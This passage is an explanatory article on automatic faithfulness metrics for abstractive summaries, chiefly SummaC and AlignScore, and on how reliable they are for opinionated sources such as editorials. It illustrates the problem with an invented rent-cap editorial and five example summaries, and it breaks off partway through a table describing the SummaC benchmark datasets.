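# Faithfulness metrics for abstractive summaries and their reliability on opinionated source text

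## What it means for a summary of an opinionated text to be faithful

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten one or more source documents while keeping their main information. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, as chatbots and AI search engines do. The new sentences may contain statements that the source does not support, a risk that copying mostly avoids. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis in which one in nine claims in those summaries lacked support in the cited pages.

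A faithfulness metric is a program that compares a summary with its source and returns a score. A low score is supposed to warn that the summary says things the source doesn't support. The reputations of two of the best-known metrics, SummaC and AlignScore, rest mainly on tests with news reports. People also want summaries of editorials, speeches, reviews and debates, and it is far from obvious that a score means the same thing for those texts. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "faithful" means.

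### Why counting shared words was not enough

For years researchers graded summarisers with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and short word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a human. A summary can score highly on ROUGE even if it contradicts the reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate this with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, which adds only the word "not". If the first sentence is the reference, all seven of its words appear in the eight-word negation. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, combines the shares of matching words in the two sentences (7/7 and 7/8) into a score of about 0.93 out of 1.

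Reference summaries can be unfaithful too. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference. Journalists often put details in the opening that the rest of the article never repeats. As a result, annotators found unsupported material in 76.9% of the references, so a summariser that matched them perfectly would be unfaithful most of the time.

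A summariser could therefore score well on ROUGE and still make many errors. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, checked 200 abstractive summaries by hand and found consistency errors in 60. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found that comparing the summary with the source instead of a reference helps only while the summariser stays close to the source's wording. In one of their examples, the article reports the death of the world's oldest person and gives her date of birth, 5 March 1898. The summariser, using only words that occur in the article, wrote that she died on that date.

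### Faithful, true and complete

A summary is faithful, or "factually consistent", when its source supports every statement in it. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, counts a summary sentence as faithful if the document states or implies it.

Maynez and colleagues sort unfaithful content by where it comes from. An intrinsic error distorts material in the source, and an extrinsic error adds material from outside it. Their example is an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system called Sadiq Khan, whom the article names as Goldsmith's likely rival, a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but the summary connects them wrongly. Another system wrote of "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic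 error because no Nigel appears in the article.

Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is truth about the world. A third system correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gives the year. In the paper that introduced SummaC, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022) call a summary with such an addition "accurate but inconsistent". A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats falsehoods from the article.

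Researchers disagree about whether a summary makes an error when it adds true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they improve the summary, though over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their data were wrong. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics on eleven datasets, judges summaries only against the source, partly because judgements of truth depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. This stricter standard is hard to avoid for opinionated sources. If a columnist predicts that a tax will ruin the town, someone summarising the column can check whether the columnist made that prediction but can't settle whether it is right.

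Coverage, the share of the source's main points that a summary includes, is a separate matter again. As Maynez and colleagues note, a document always entails its own first sentence, so a summariser could secure perfect faithfulness by copying that sentence and stopping. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, put the two properties into formulas for summaries of political opinion. Let *K* be the number of key points in the source, *g* the number of them in the summary, and *b* the number of points in the summary that the source does not support or that run against it. Then

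coverage = *g* / *K*  and  faithfulness = *g* / (*g* + *b*).

A summary with three of a source's five key points, plus one point taken from the opposing side, has a coverage of 0.6 and a faithfulness of 0.75.

### Entailment as a test of support

Many metrics rest on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs for it by showing crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asking for new captions. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." and a hypothesis for each label:

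| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Must be true if the premise is |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | May or may not be true |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Cannot be true of the same scene |

Entailment, with the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, is close to what researchers mean by faithfulness. The labels "contradiction" and "neutral" correspond only loosely to intrinsic and extrinsic errors, respectively. The claim that Khan was once mayor is an intrinsic error, but its label would be "neutral" because nothing in the Goldsmith article rules it out. The captions are also rather literal descriptions of scenes, in which nobody argues a case or quotes an opponent.

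### How researchers judge a metric

To test a metric, researchers gather summaries whose quality they already know, usually from human labels, and see how well the scores fit.

Balanced accuracy, which suits yes-or-no labels, is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the metric passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Suppose eight of ten summaries are faithful. A metric that passes all ten is right 80% of the time but flags neither of the unfaithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. A metric that passes six of the eight faithful summaries and flags one of the two unfaithful ones gets (75% + 50%) / 2 = 62.5%. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the proportion of faithful summaries ranges from 6% to 91% across the datasets in their benchmark.

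Balanced accuracy requires a threshold, a score below which a summary fails, but ROC-AUC does not. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. If two faithful summaries score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unfaithful ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the faithful summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

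When people have graded summaries on a scale, rank correlation measures how closely a metric's ordering matches theirs, from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Spearman's coefficient is the usual measure. If people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and the metric ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Real values are usually much lower. Maynez and colleagues obtained 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.431 for an entailment model against human labels of faithfulness on XSum. The entailment result was encouraging, but Durmus and colleagues got coefficients close to zero when they tried an older entailment model on news summaries, which they attributed to the model's reliance on shared words.

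Winrate compares only summaries of the same source. Ri and colleagues pair them up and count how often the metric gives the better summary the higher score, then average over sources. For example, three summaries with true faithfulness of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 might receive scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The metric misorders the first two summaries but orders the other two pairs correctly, for a winrate of 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. A metric can have a high overall rank correlation but a low winrate if it separates articles with mostly good summaries from articles with mostly bad ones but hardly distinguishes between summaries of the same article.

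### What makes a source opinionated

An opinionated source takes a stance for or against something. According to *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts* (2021), the main claim of a long argumentative text expresses this stance. The paper also distinguishes a conclusion that merely signals the stance ("Caffeine is good") from one with content ("Caffeine improves physical performance").

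An opinionated source usually has an argumentative structure as well. The writer makes and supports claims, and may concede a point to the other side before rebutting the conclusion they draw from it. A sentence copied from an editorial can therefore state a view the writer is about to reject. Syed, El Baff and colleagues (2020), in *News Editorials*, contrast this structure with that of a news report, which puts its main information at the top, so a summariser can do fairly well by copying the opening. An editorial may open with an anecdote or a question and leave the thesis for the reader to infer.

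Framing, the choice of emphasis and wording that steers how readers understand the same facts, also matters. Writers often frame facts with emotional language. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) study moral framing, which presents actions as right or wrong. They discuss a news article that quotes campaign groups' harsh words about a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would lose the force of the condemnation, which the journalist chose to quote.

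A reader may want a summary to preserve at least four things: the statements made, who made each one, the tone, and the balance between the sides. Not every reader wants all four. Syed and colleagues require a good summary of an editorial to be persuasive in its own right, but someone who wants a neutral briefing of its argument might consider that a fault.

Faithfulness metrics were designed for factual statements. *TRUE* explicitly excludes opinions from the "factual information" that has to match the source. The SummaC benchmark consists entirely of news summaries, and Ri and colleagues observe that metrics from news summarisation had been used on political perspectives without being validated for them. This does not prove that the metrics fail on the other parts of an opinionated text. Attribution in particular overlaps with factual statements, because "the senator called the bill a disgrace"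 reports something checkable about the senator. Tang and colleagues include "Stating Opinion As Fact" among their types of factual error. In their example, a summary states as fact that airlines "have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which the source gives as one speaker's view.

The EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, coordinated a BBC-led study in which journalists rated more than 3,000 AI answers to news questions. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact as distinct criteria. DW, one of the broadcasters involved, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, but only 20% had major factual errors. A check for factual errors alone would have passed many answers that the journalists faulted.

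### An invented editorial and five summaries

The following editorial is invented, and short enough to show each kind of loss separately.

1. Landlords say a rent cap will stop new building.
2. They are right that building slowed in the first year elsewhere.
3. But it recovered by the third year.
4. Meanwhile families are being thrown out of their homes.
5. The council should pass the cap.

Sentence 1 attributes a claim to opponents of the cap, sentence 2 concedes part of it, and sentence 3 rebuts what remains. Sentence 4 brings in the moral charge. The thesis comes last. Here are five summaries, also invented:

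| Name | Summary |
|---|---|
| Fair | Landlords say a rent cap will stop new building. The writer replies that building slowed elsewhere in the first year but recovered by the third. Families are being thrown out of their homes, the writer says, and the council should pass the cap. |
| Claim as fact | A rent cap will stop new building. Families are being thrown out of their homes, the writer says, and the council should pass the cap. |
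| Concession only | The writer agrees with landlords that building slowed in the first year elsewhere. |
| Softened | Landlords say a rent cap will stop new building. The writer replies that building slowed elsewhere in the first year but recovered by the third. Some families are moving, the writer says, and the council should pass the cap. |
| Reversed | The writer opposes the rent cap. |

The fair summary has no serious faults. It is no shorter than the editorial, but only because the example is so small.

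The claim-as-fact summary omits the words "Landlords say." The editorial supports the statement that landlords predict a cap would stop building, but not the prediction itself, which the writer goes on to dispute. The summary is therefore unfaithful even if a cap really would stop building, which is a separate question of factuality. Because the summary also leaves out the recovery in the third year, it gives readers no hint that anyone disagrees.

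The concession-only summary is accurate in what it includes, since the writer does agree with the landlords on that point. But without the rebuttal and the thesis, a reader will probably take the writer for an ally of the landlords. Low coverage is part of the problem, but the choice of sentence matters more, because a summary consisting only of sentence 5 would be just as short and far less misleading.

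"Some families are moving" is not exactly false either, because people who lose their homes do move. But the softened summary removes the force and the blame, and "some" makes the problem sound smaller. These changes mainly affect tone, though one could fairly object that the summary also omits the fact of eviction. Tone and content are hard to separate here, which complicates any claim that a metric measures one and ignores the other.

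The reversed summary gets the writer's stance wrong. Sentence 5 contradicts it, and the error is intrinsic because the writer and the cap both come from the source and only the relation between them has changed. To detect the error, a reader or a program has to infer that someone who writes "The council should pass the cap" supports the cap, because the editorial never explicitly says that the writer supports it.

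## How SummaC and AlignScore compute a score

Since entailment is so close to faithfulness, the obvious metric is an NLI model that takes the whole source as its premise and the summary as its hypothesis. Early versions did little better than guessing. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested two of them in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, comparing each of 503 sentences from machine-written news summaries with the full article. A language model trained on a standard NLI dataset had a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, and the same model trained on a fact-checking dataset reached 52.1%.

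SummaC uses existing NLI models but changes their input. It compares the source and summary sentence by sentence, then combines the results. AlignScore combines results in nearly the same way, but it uses a newly trained model and gives it longer stretches of the source.

### Why NLI models failed on whole documents

Most NLI training pairs consist of two single sentences, whereas a news article may have fifty. In pilot experiments, Laban and colleagues found that NLI models performed poorly on documents of that length. The models can also fail on short documents. In one of their examples, a four-sentence document supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. Given both full texts, an NLI model assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. When it compared one sentence from each text at a time, it gave the third summary sentence an entailment probability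 of at most 0.04. *Falsesum* (2022), which introduces a method for generating document-length NLI examples, also attributes the poor results largely to the design of NLI datasets.

Splitting the texts only partly solves the problem, however. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) had already compared texts sentence by sentence, using NLI scores to pick the best of five alternative summaries for each of 200 news articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summariser's top-ranked summary was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Choosing by the worst NLI model's scores raised the figure to 51.4%, about the same as choosing at random. Choosing by the scores of BERT, the most accurate of the five NLI models tested on ordinary NLI tests, lowered it to 28.0%.

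All five models could give a false summary sentence a high score because it shared words with the article. One article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summary sentence stated that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Every model gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%.

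SummaC succeeds partly because it uses better NLI models. When Laban and colleagues tried one of Falke's older models in their system, they got a balanced accuracy of 56.9%, compared with 72.1% for the model they eventually chose.

### SummaC-ZS: the best match for each sentence, then the average

SummaC-ZS works in four steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run every pair through an NLI model, with the source sentence as premise and the summary sentence as hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment.
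3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the highest probabilities over the summary sentences.

If *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, then

SummaC-ZS = mean over *j* of [ max over *i* of *E*(*i*, *j*) ].

"ZS" stands for "zero-shot", because the method needs no training beyond that of the NLI model. Here are the probabilities for the four-sentence document and its three-sentence summary:

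| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Deleting the unsupported third sentence would raise it to (0.98 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.985.

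Falke and colleagues used the same formula and explained why. It takes the maximum over source sentences because one is enough to support a summary sentence, then averages over summary sentences because each of them needs support. Laban and colleagues tried the minimum, mean and maximum at each step. Maximum followed by mean did best, at 72.1%. Averaging at both steps gave 62.8%, and scoring a summary by its worst sentence gave 68.8%.

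Averaging the sentence scores can hide a fabricated sentence in a long summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a fabricated tenth scores 0.04, the summary scores 0.886. A two-sentence summary with scores of 0.98 and 0.70 scores lower, at 0.84, even though its worst error may be a loose paraphrase.

The method also ignores the NLI model's contradiction probabilities. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this type of scoring with the source "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks." For the first source sentence, the model gives a probability of 0.90 for contradiction and 0.03 for entailment. For the sentence about the fans, it gives 0.90 for neutral and 0.08 for entailment. The final score is the higher entailment probability, 0.08. This score is rightly low, but it comes from the irrelevant sentence and doesn't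 reflect the contradiction. Laban and colleagues tried adding the contradiction probabilities to the trained version of SummaC. This helped slightly with two of three NLI models but not with the default one, so SummaC uses entailment alone. The choice does little harm on news summaries, though it could matter more when a source states a claim in order to rebut it.

### SummaC-Conv: a small trained layer

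A maximum depends on a single number, and NLI models sometimes give a high probability to a pair of unrelated sentences. SummaC-Conv reduces this risk by using all the probabilities in a column. It sorts them into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each, which makes a histogram. With five bins, the three columns in the example become:

| | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to under 0.4 | 0.4 to under 0.6 | 0.6 to under 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
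|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real system has 50 bins, each 0.02 wide, because accuracy improved up to that number and then levelled off. A single trained convolutional layer (hence "Conv") turns each histogram into a score for the sentence, essentially by multiplying the count in each bin by that bin's weight and adding up the results. The final score is again the average over the summary sentences.

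Because SummaC-Conv's histograms contain counts, irrelevant material in the source can change the score. Adding ten unrelated sentences to a source adds ten counts to the low bins of every histogram, but it leaves a SummaC-ZS score unchanged unless one of them scores above the existing maximum. Low SummaC-Conv scores are also harder to explain because they combine evidence from the whole document. With SummaC-ZS, a user can find the summary sentence that lacks support and its closest match in the source.

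With so few weights to set, Laban and colleagues needed only 10,000 training examples. They took these from the million or so that Kryściński and colleagues had generated for FactCC, a rival metric. To make an example, a program takes a sentence from a CNN or Daily Mail article. For a faithful example, it leaves the sentence alone or paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back. For an unfaithful one, it applies a rule:

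- **Negation:** "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".
- **Number swap:** a debt of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million.
- **Name swap:** a remark by the football coach Guy Luzon becomes a remark by "Bordeaux".
- **Pronoun swap:** "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife".

The name swap can attribute a quotation to the wrong speaker. But none of the rules removes an attribution altogether, as the claim-as-fact summary of the rent-cap editorial does by dropping "Landlords say", and none replaces a harsh phrase with a mild one. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because the trained layer receives only histograms of probabilities, not words. Any sensitivity to attribution or tone has to come from the NLI model that produces those probabilities.

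### How much the size of the pieces matters

Laban and colleagues repeated their tests with larger and smaller pieces of text, using two NLI models. One was trained on MNLI, a large general NLI dataset. The other, SummaC's default, was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset full of nearly identical texts that call for different answers. The table shows balanced accuracy on their news benchmark for six of the eight combinations they tried.

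| Source piece | Summary piece | MNLI, ZS | MNLI, Conv | MNLI + VitaminC, ZS | MNLI + VitaminC, Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Sentence | Whole text | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

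(SummaC-Conv has no entries for whole sources because each histogram would contain only one value.)

For the MNLI model, accuracy rises from 56.4% when the system compares whole texts to 73.5% when it compares two-sentence blocks of the source with single summary sentences. Most of the gain comes from splitting the texts, and about two points come from the trained layer. Comparing single source sentences with a whole summary works badly, since one sentence rarely supports everything in a summary.

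With the default model, however, SummaC-ZS scores 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs, and slightly higher when it compares the whole source with single summary sentences. Laban and colleagues suggest that this model is more robust to the size of the pieces, but they still recommend sentence pairs. The paper presents sentence-level input as the key to making NLI models work for this purpose. Its results support that claim strongly for the model trained on MNLI alone, but only weakly for the default model. For the default model, splitting the source is useful mainly because it makes the trained layer possible.

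The choice of NLI training data also affects accuracy. Among large models, one trained only on SNLI, the photo-caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues, had the lowest accuracy, at 66.6% with SummaC-ZS and 62.4% with SummaC-Conv. MNLI alone gave 70.9% and 73.0%, and adding VitaminC gave 72.1% and 74.4%. Laban and colleagues had expected SNLI to do badly because photo captions are so unlike news. If they are right about the reason, accuracy may also drop when models move from news to editorials, which their benchmark doesn't test.

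Checking every pair is also slow. On one GPU, SummaC processed about 430 news articles a minute, compared with 6,200 for an NLI model that took each article as a single input.

### AlignScore: one model trained on seven tasks

In *ALIGNSCORE*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that metrics trained on one kind of data, such as NLI pairs, generalise poorly to other kinds of text and error. They trained a model to judge a broader relation called alignment. A text *b* aligns with a text *a* if all the information in *b* is present in *a* and does not contradict *a*. A summary therefore fails to align with its source if it adds information the source lacks (an extrinsic error) or contradicts the source.

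Datasets for many other language tasks contain judgements of roughly this kind. Zha and colleagues converted 15 of them, from seven tasks, into labelled pairs of texts. Some needed little work, since a sentence and its paraphrase already form an aligned pair. For question-answering datasets, they used a language model to merge each question and answer into a statement. For example, one passage gives the address of the *Times Literary Supplement*'s offices, so the merged statement about the address aligns with the passage. According to another passage, a Qing commander executed supporters of a rebellion in Tibet and changed the political structure, "as in 1723 and 1728". The passage doesn't answer the question of what he did in "1732 and 1728". The merged statement that he executed the rebels' supporters in those years is therefore labelled "not aligned".

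AlignScore's training data also includes some automatically generated examples. To make an unaligned text, a program hid a quarter of the words in an aligned one and had a language model fill the gaps.

The underlying language model is RoBERTa, in a version with 125 million parameters ("base") or 355 million ("large"). It takes both texts together and produces a numerical representation of the pair. Three output layers, or heads, use this representation:

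| Head | Output | Tasks that train it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way | Probabilities of "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral" | NLI (except one dataset), fact verification |
| Binary | Probability of "aligned" as opposed to "not aligned" | Paraphrase, question answering, retrieval, summarisation, and the remaining NLI dataset |
| Regression | A number from 0 to 1 | Sentence similarity |

Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the three heads' errors. To score a summary, AlignScore uses only the probability of "aligned" from the three-way head, which performed better than the other two in the paper's tests. Only five of the 15 datasets trained this head. The other ten affected the score indirectly, by changing the RoBERTa model that all three heads share.

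### Why AlignScore uses chunks

AlignScore splits the summary into sentences but the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, always breaking between sentences. A token is a word or part of a word, and 350 of them come to roughly 260 English words. The formula is

AlignScore = mean over summary sentences *j* of [ max over source chunks *i* of *P*(aligned | chunk *i*, sentence *j*) ].

Apart from the size of the source pieces and the model that supplies the probabilities, this is SummaC-ZS.

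Zha and colleagues give two reasons for splitting the source into chunks and one for splitting the summary into sentences. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, so a metric that fed it a long article whole could lose the end without warning. Chunks avoid this and leave room for the summary sentence. The method uses chunks rather than single source sentences because the support for a summary sentence often lies in several places. It splits the summary because the model tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and averaging over summary sentences produces a more graded score.

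The rent-cap editorial illustrates the second reason. The fair summary says that "building slowed elsewhere in the first year but recovered by the third". The editorial reports the slowdown in one sentence and the recovery in the next, so neither sentence supports the whole statement. SummaC would compare each of the summary's three sentences with each of the editorial's five, and each of those 15 comparisons would contain no more than half of the evidence for that statement. AlignScore would need only three comparisons, each with all the evidence, because the entire editorial fits into one chunk. An 800-word newspaper column would make three or four chunks, and a rebuttal could land in a different chunk from the claim it answers.

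In tests with the base model, chunks gave better results than whole documents or two methods that match individual sentences. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, however, paragraphs did worse than sentences with the MNLI model and about as well as sentences with the default model, so the best size evidently depends on the model's training.

### What the models learned from

Zha and colleagues used at most 500,000 examples from each dataset, for a total of about 4.7 million. The numbers below are the dataset sizes they report, capped at 500,000.

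| Task | Datasets | Examples | Main kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | SNLI, MultiNLI (MNLI), Adversarial NLI, DocNLI | 1,556,000 | Photo captions, mixed genres, longer documents |
| Paraphrase | QQP, PAWS, WikiText-103 | 1,364,000 | Questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia |
| Fact verification | FEVER, VitaminC | 579,000 | Claims about Wikipedia passages |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO | 500,000 | Search questions and web passages |
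| Question answering | SQuAD v2, RACE | 481,000 | Wikipedia, school reading exams |
| Summarisation | WikiHow | 157,000 | How-to articles |
| Sentence similarity | SICK, STS Benchmark | 10,000 | Short sentences |

None of the 15 datasets is a collection of editorials, speeches, reviews or debates, but some contain opinion. MultiNLI draws partly on the magazine *Slate*, and Adversarial NLI includes a few excerpts from court hearings and presidential debates. RACE, whose questions come from English exams, comes closest to testing the skill needed to read an editorial. In a sample that Zha and colleagues show, the student has to complete "It can be inferred that". The correct answer, that people misunderstand career decisions, seems to be the writer's point and not a detail in the passage.

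Still, none of AlignScore's seven training tasks targets the features that distinguish opinionated sources. A model could learn something about attribution from NLI pairs that happen to involve it, but no task systematically trains it to recognize that "landlords say a cap will stop building" does not support "a cap will stop building". The tasks also don't train a model to identify a writer's overall stance or detect when a summary has softened a condemnation. SummaC has no advantage here, since its default NLI model was trained on MNLI and VitaminC, both of which AlignScore also uses.

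The metrics may still handle opinions like those quoted in news reports. The paper illustrates AlignScore with an article in which the football manager Steve Bruce is "adamant" that he can keep Hull City in the Premier League. The summary calls him "confident". A model needs no special training in argument to connect those words, but it may not detect the drop in intensity.

Length may be a problem even for neutral text. In the five datasets that train the three-way head, the average source text ranges from 13 to 54 words. AlignScore uses the same head to score summaries against chunks about five times as long as the highest of these averages. DocNLI, RACE and WikiHow, which together supply about a fifth of the training examples, have source texts that average more than 250 words, but they train only the binary head directly.

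To find out which tasks mattered, Zha and colleagues retrained the base model seven times, leaving out one source of data each time. They counted the automatically generated examples as one source and kept WikiHow in every run. Removing question answering hurt performance most, followed by removing fact verification. Surprisingly, removing NLI, the task SummaC depends on, improved performance on most benchmarks. They suggest that this is because NLI texts are too short to resemble real sources and the other tasks have larger and better datasets. All the changes were small, within about 0.06 on scales that run up to 1, so the experiment is better evidence of how the tasks rank than of how much each one matters.

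### Other ways to score a summary

Question-answering metrics test a summary with questions about its details. Fabbri and colleagues' QAFactEval picks out noun phrases in the summary, generates a question that each phrase answers, answers the questions from the source, and measures how well the two sets of answers match. For "The Knicks beat the Bucks", it selects "the Bucks" and generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" The answer from the source is "the Rockets", a poor match that scores 0.20. A question that the source cannot answer scores zero. The method shows which detail is wrong, but it needs several models and runs slowly. Its focus on noun phrases suggests that it would catch a wrong name more readily than a wrong attitude.

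UniEval scores a summary by putting yes-or-no questions to a language model. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the model, T5, to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Different questions cover coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, which is their word for faithfulness. For consistency, UniEval averages the scores of the summary's sentences. Its unfaithful training examples come from rules much like FactCC's, plus one that replaces words with their opposites. This last rule at least resembles the error in the reversed summary of the editorial, in which the writer opposes the cap.

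MiniCheck is a 770-million-parameter model that decides whether a document supports a single sentence. *MiniCheck* (2024) argues that earlier metrics overlook some of the facts in a complex sentence and struggle to combine evidence from several places. To teach both skills, its developers used GPT-3.5 to break claims into individual facts and GPT-4 to write documents in which each fact can be inferred only by combining two sentences. Removing either sentence usually leaves a document that no longer supports the claim. They trained the model on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 difficult NLI pairs. If there are several source documents, MiniCheck uses the highest score among them, and a sentence passes if its score exceeds 0.5.

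One of the paper's hard cases is a summary that misreports an opinion. In a broadcast interview, a commentator accepts that airlines can't control the weather but rejects the same excuse for labour problems. According to the summary, some airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That is true of labour problems but not of the weather. To catch the error, a checker has to treat the two issues separately and combine several remarks, as it would for much of an editorial.

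An LLM judge needs a prompt but no special training. Zha and colleagues describe two early forms. In G-Eval, the model reasons through the evaluation and then fills in a form, while GPTScore uses the probability that the model would generate the summary after reading the prompt. More recent judges often give scores. Under the prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the judge reads a source with six summaries and scores each from 1 to 5 on faithfulness and three other qualities. It must first check each claim against the source, but it may also use outside references for general knowledge that the source assumes. A judge that does so might accept a true addition that Laban and colleagues would count as an error. Anyone comparing a judge's scores with those of another metric therefore needs to read the prompt first.

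*MiniCheck* estimates that checking about 13,000 claims costs $0.20 with AlignScore, $0.24 with MiniCheck, $0.85 with SummaC and $1.87 with QAFactEval. GPT-4 cost $107 at the prices of the time.

### Which metrics are in use in 2026

AlignScore is still commonly used. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026), on updating summaries as events develop, uses it as the main automatic measure of faithfulness. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports it alongside SummaC. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) uses AlignScore, MiniCheck, FactCC, FaithLens and one other metric. FaithLens is a newer model with eight billion parameters that generates explanations for its verdicts.

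SummaC is easy to adapt to a particular kind of text because any NLI model can fill in its table of probabilities. *Less is More* (2026) applies SummaC-ZS to scientific abstracts using an NLI model trained on biomedical text, because the standard settings proved poorly suited to long biomedical articles. The same approach could work for editorials if there were NLI data on arguments to train a model.

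*CHI* (2026), which proposes a competing metric, found that MiniCheck gave perfect scores to seven of 16 summarisers, so it couldn't rank those seven. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) compared repeated summaries of the same documents and found that AlignScore varied more than BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. The paper concludes that BERTScore is more reliable, but that doesn't follow, because repeated summaries may differ in faithfulness, in which case a good metric should score them differently.

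Faithfulness metrics also help to produce summaries. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) uses an entailment model to steer a summariser away from unsupported words mid-sentence. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) generates pairs of similar summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, keeps the pairs for which SummaC-Conv and a similarity metric prefer the same summary, and trains summarisers on those preferences. It then measures the improvement with AlignScore and FactCC, among other methods. These checks are not fully independent of SummaC-Conv. Its trained layer learned from FactCC's artificial examples, and SummaC shares NLI training data with AlignScore, so the metrics may miss the same errors.

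AlignScore is also used outside research. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* explains how to use it for fact-checking in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding checks to chatbots. There it compares a chatbot's answer with material from a knowledge base. A check takes about 45 milliseconds if the model is already in memory and about 220 if it runs as a separate service. Developers have to mark the messages that need checking, and the server loads the smaller base model unless they choose the large one.

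## How well the scores agree with human labels on news

Laban and colleagues published their metrics with the SummaC benchmark, a collection of labelled summaries that several later benchmarks reuse in part. It contains 10,829 summaries from the six largest datasets of the time, about half for tuning and half for testing. Every source is a news article, some from CNN or the Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and the rest from the BBC through the XSum dataset.

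### Six datasets with six labelling rules

| Dataset | Articles | Test summaries | Share faithful | Agreement | How a summary earns the label "faithful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | 400 | 49.8% | 0.65 | It counted as correct in the ranking test by Falke and colleagues |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 1,250 | 10.2% | 0.80 | Trained annotators found no intrinsic or extrinsic error |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | 634 | 6.6% | – | One annotator found none of five "accuracy" errors |
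| FactCC | CNN/DM | 503 | 85.0% | – | The dataset's own authors judged it consistent |
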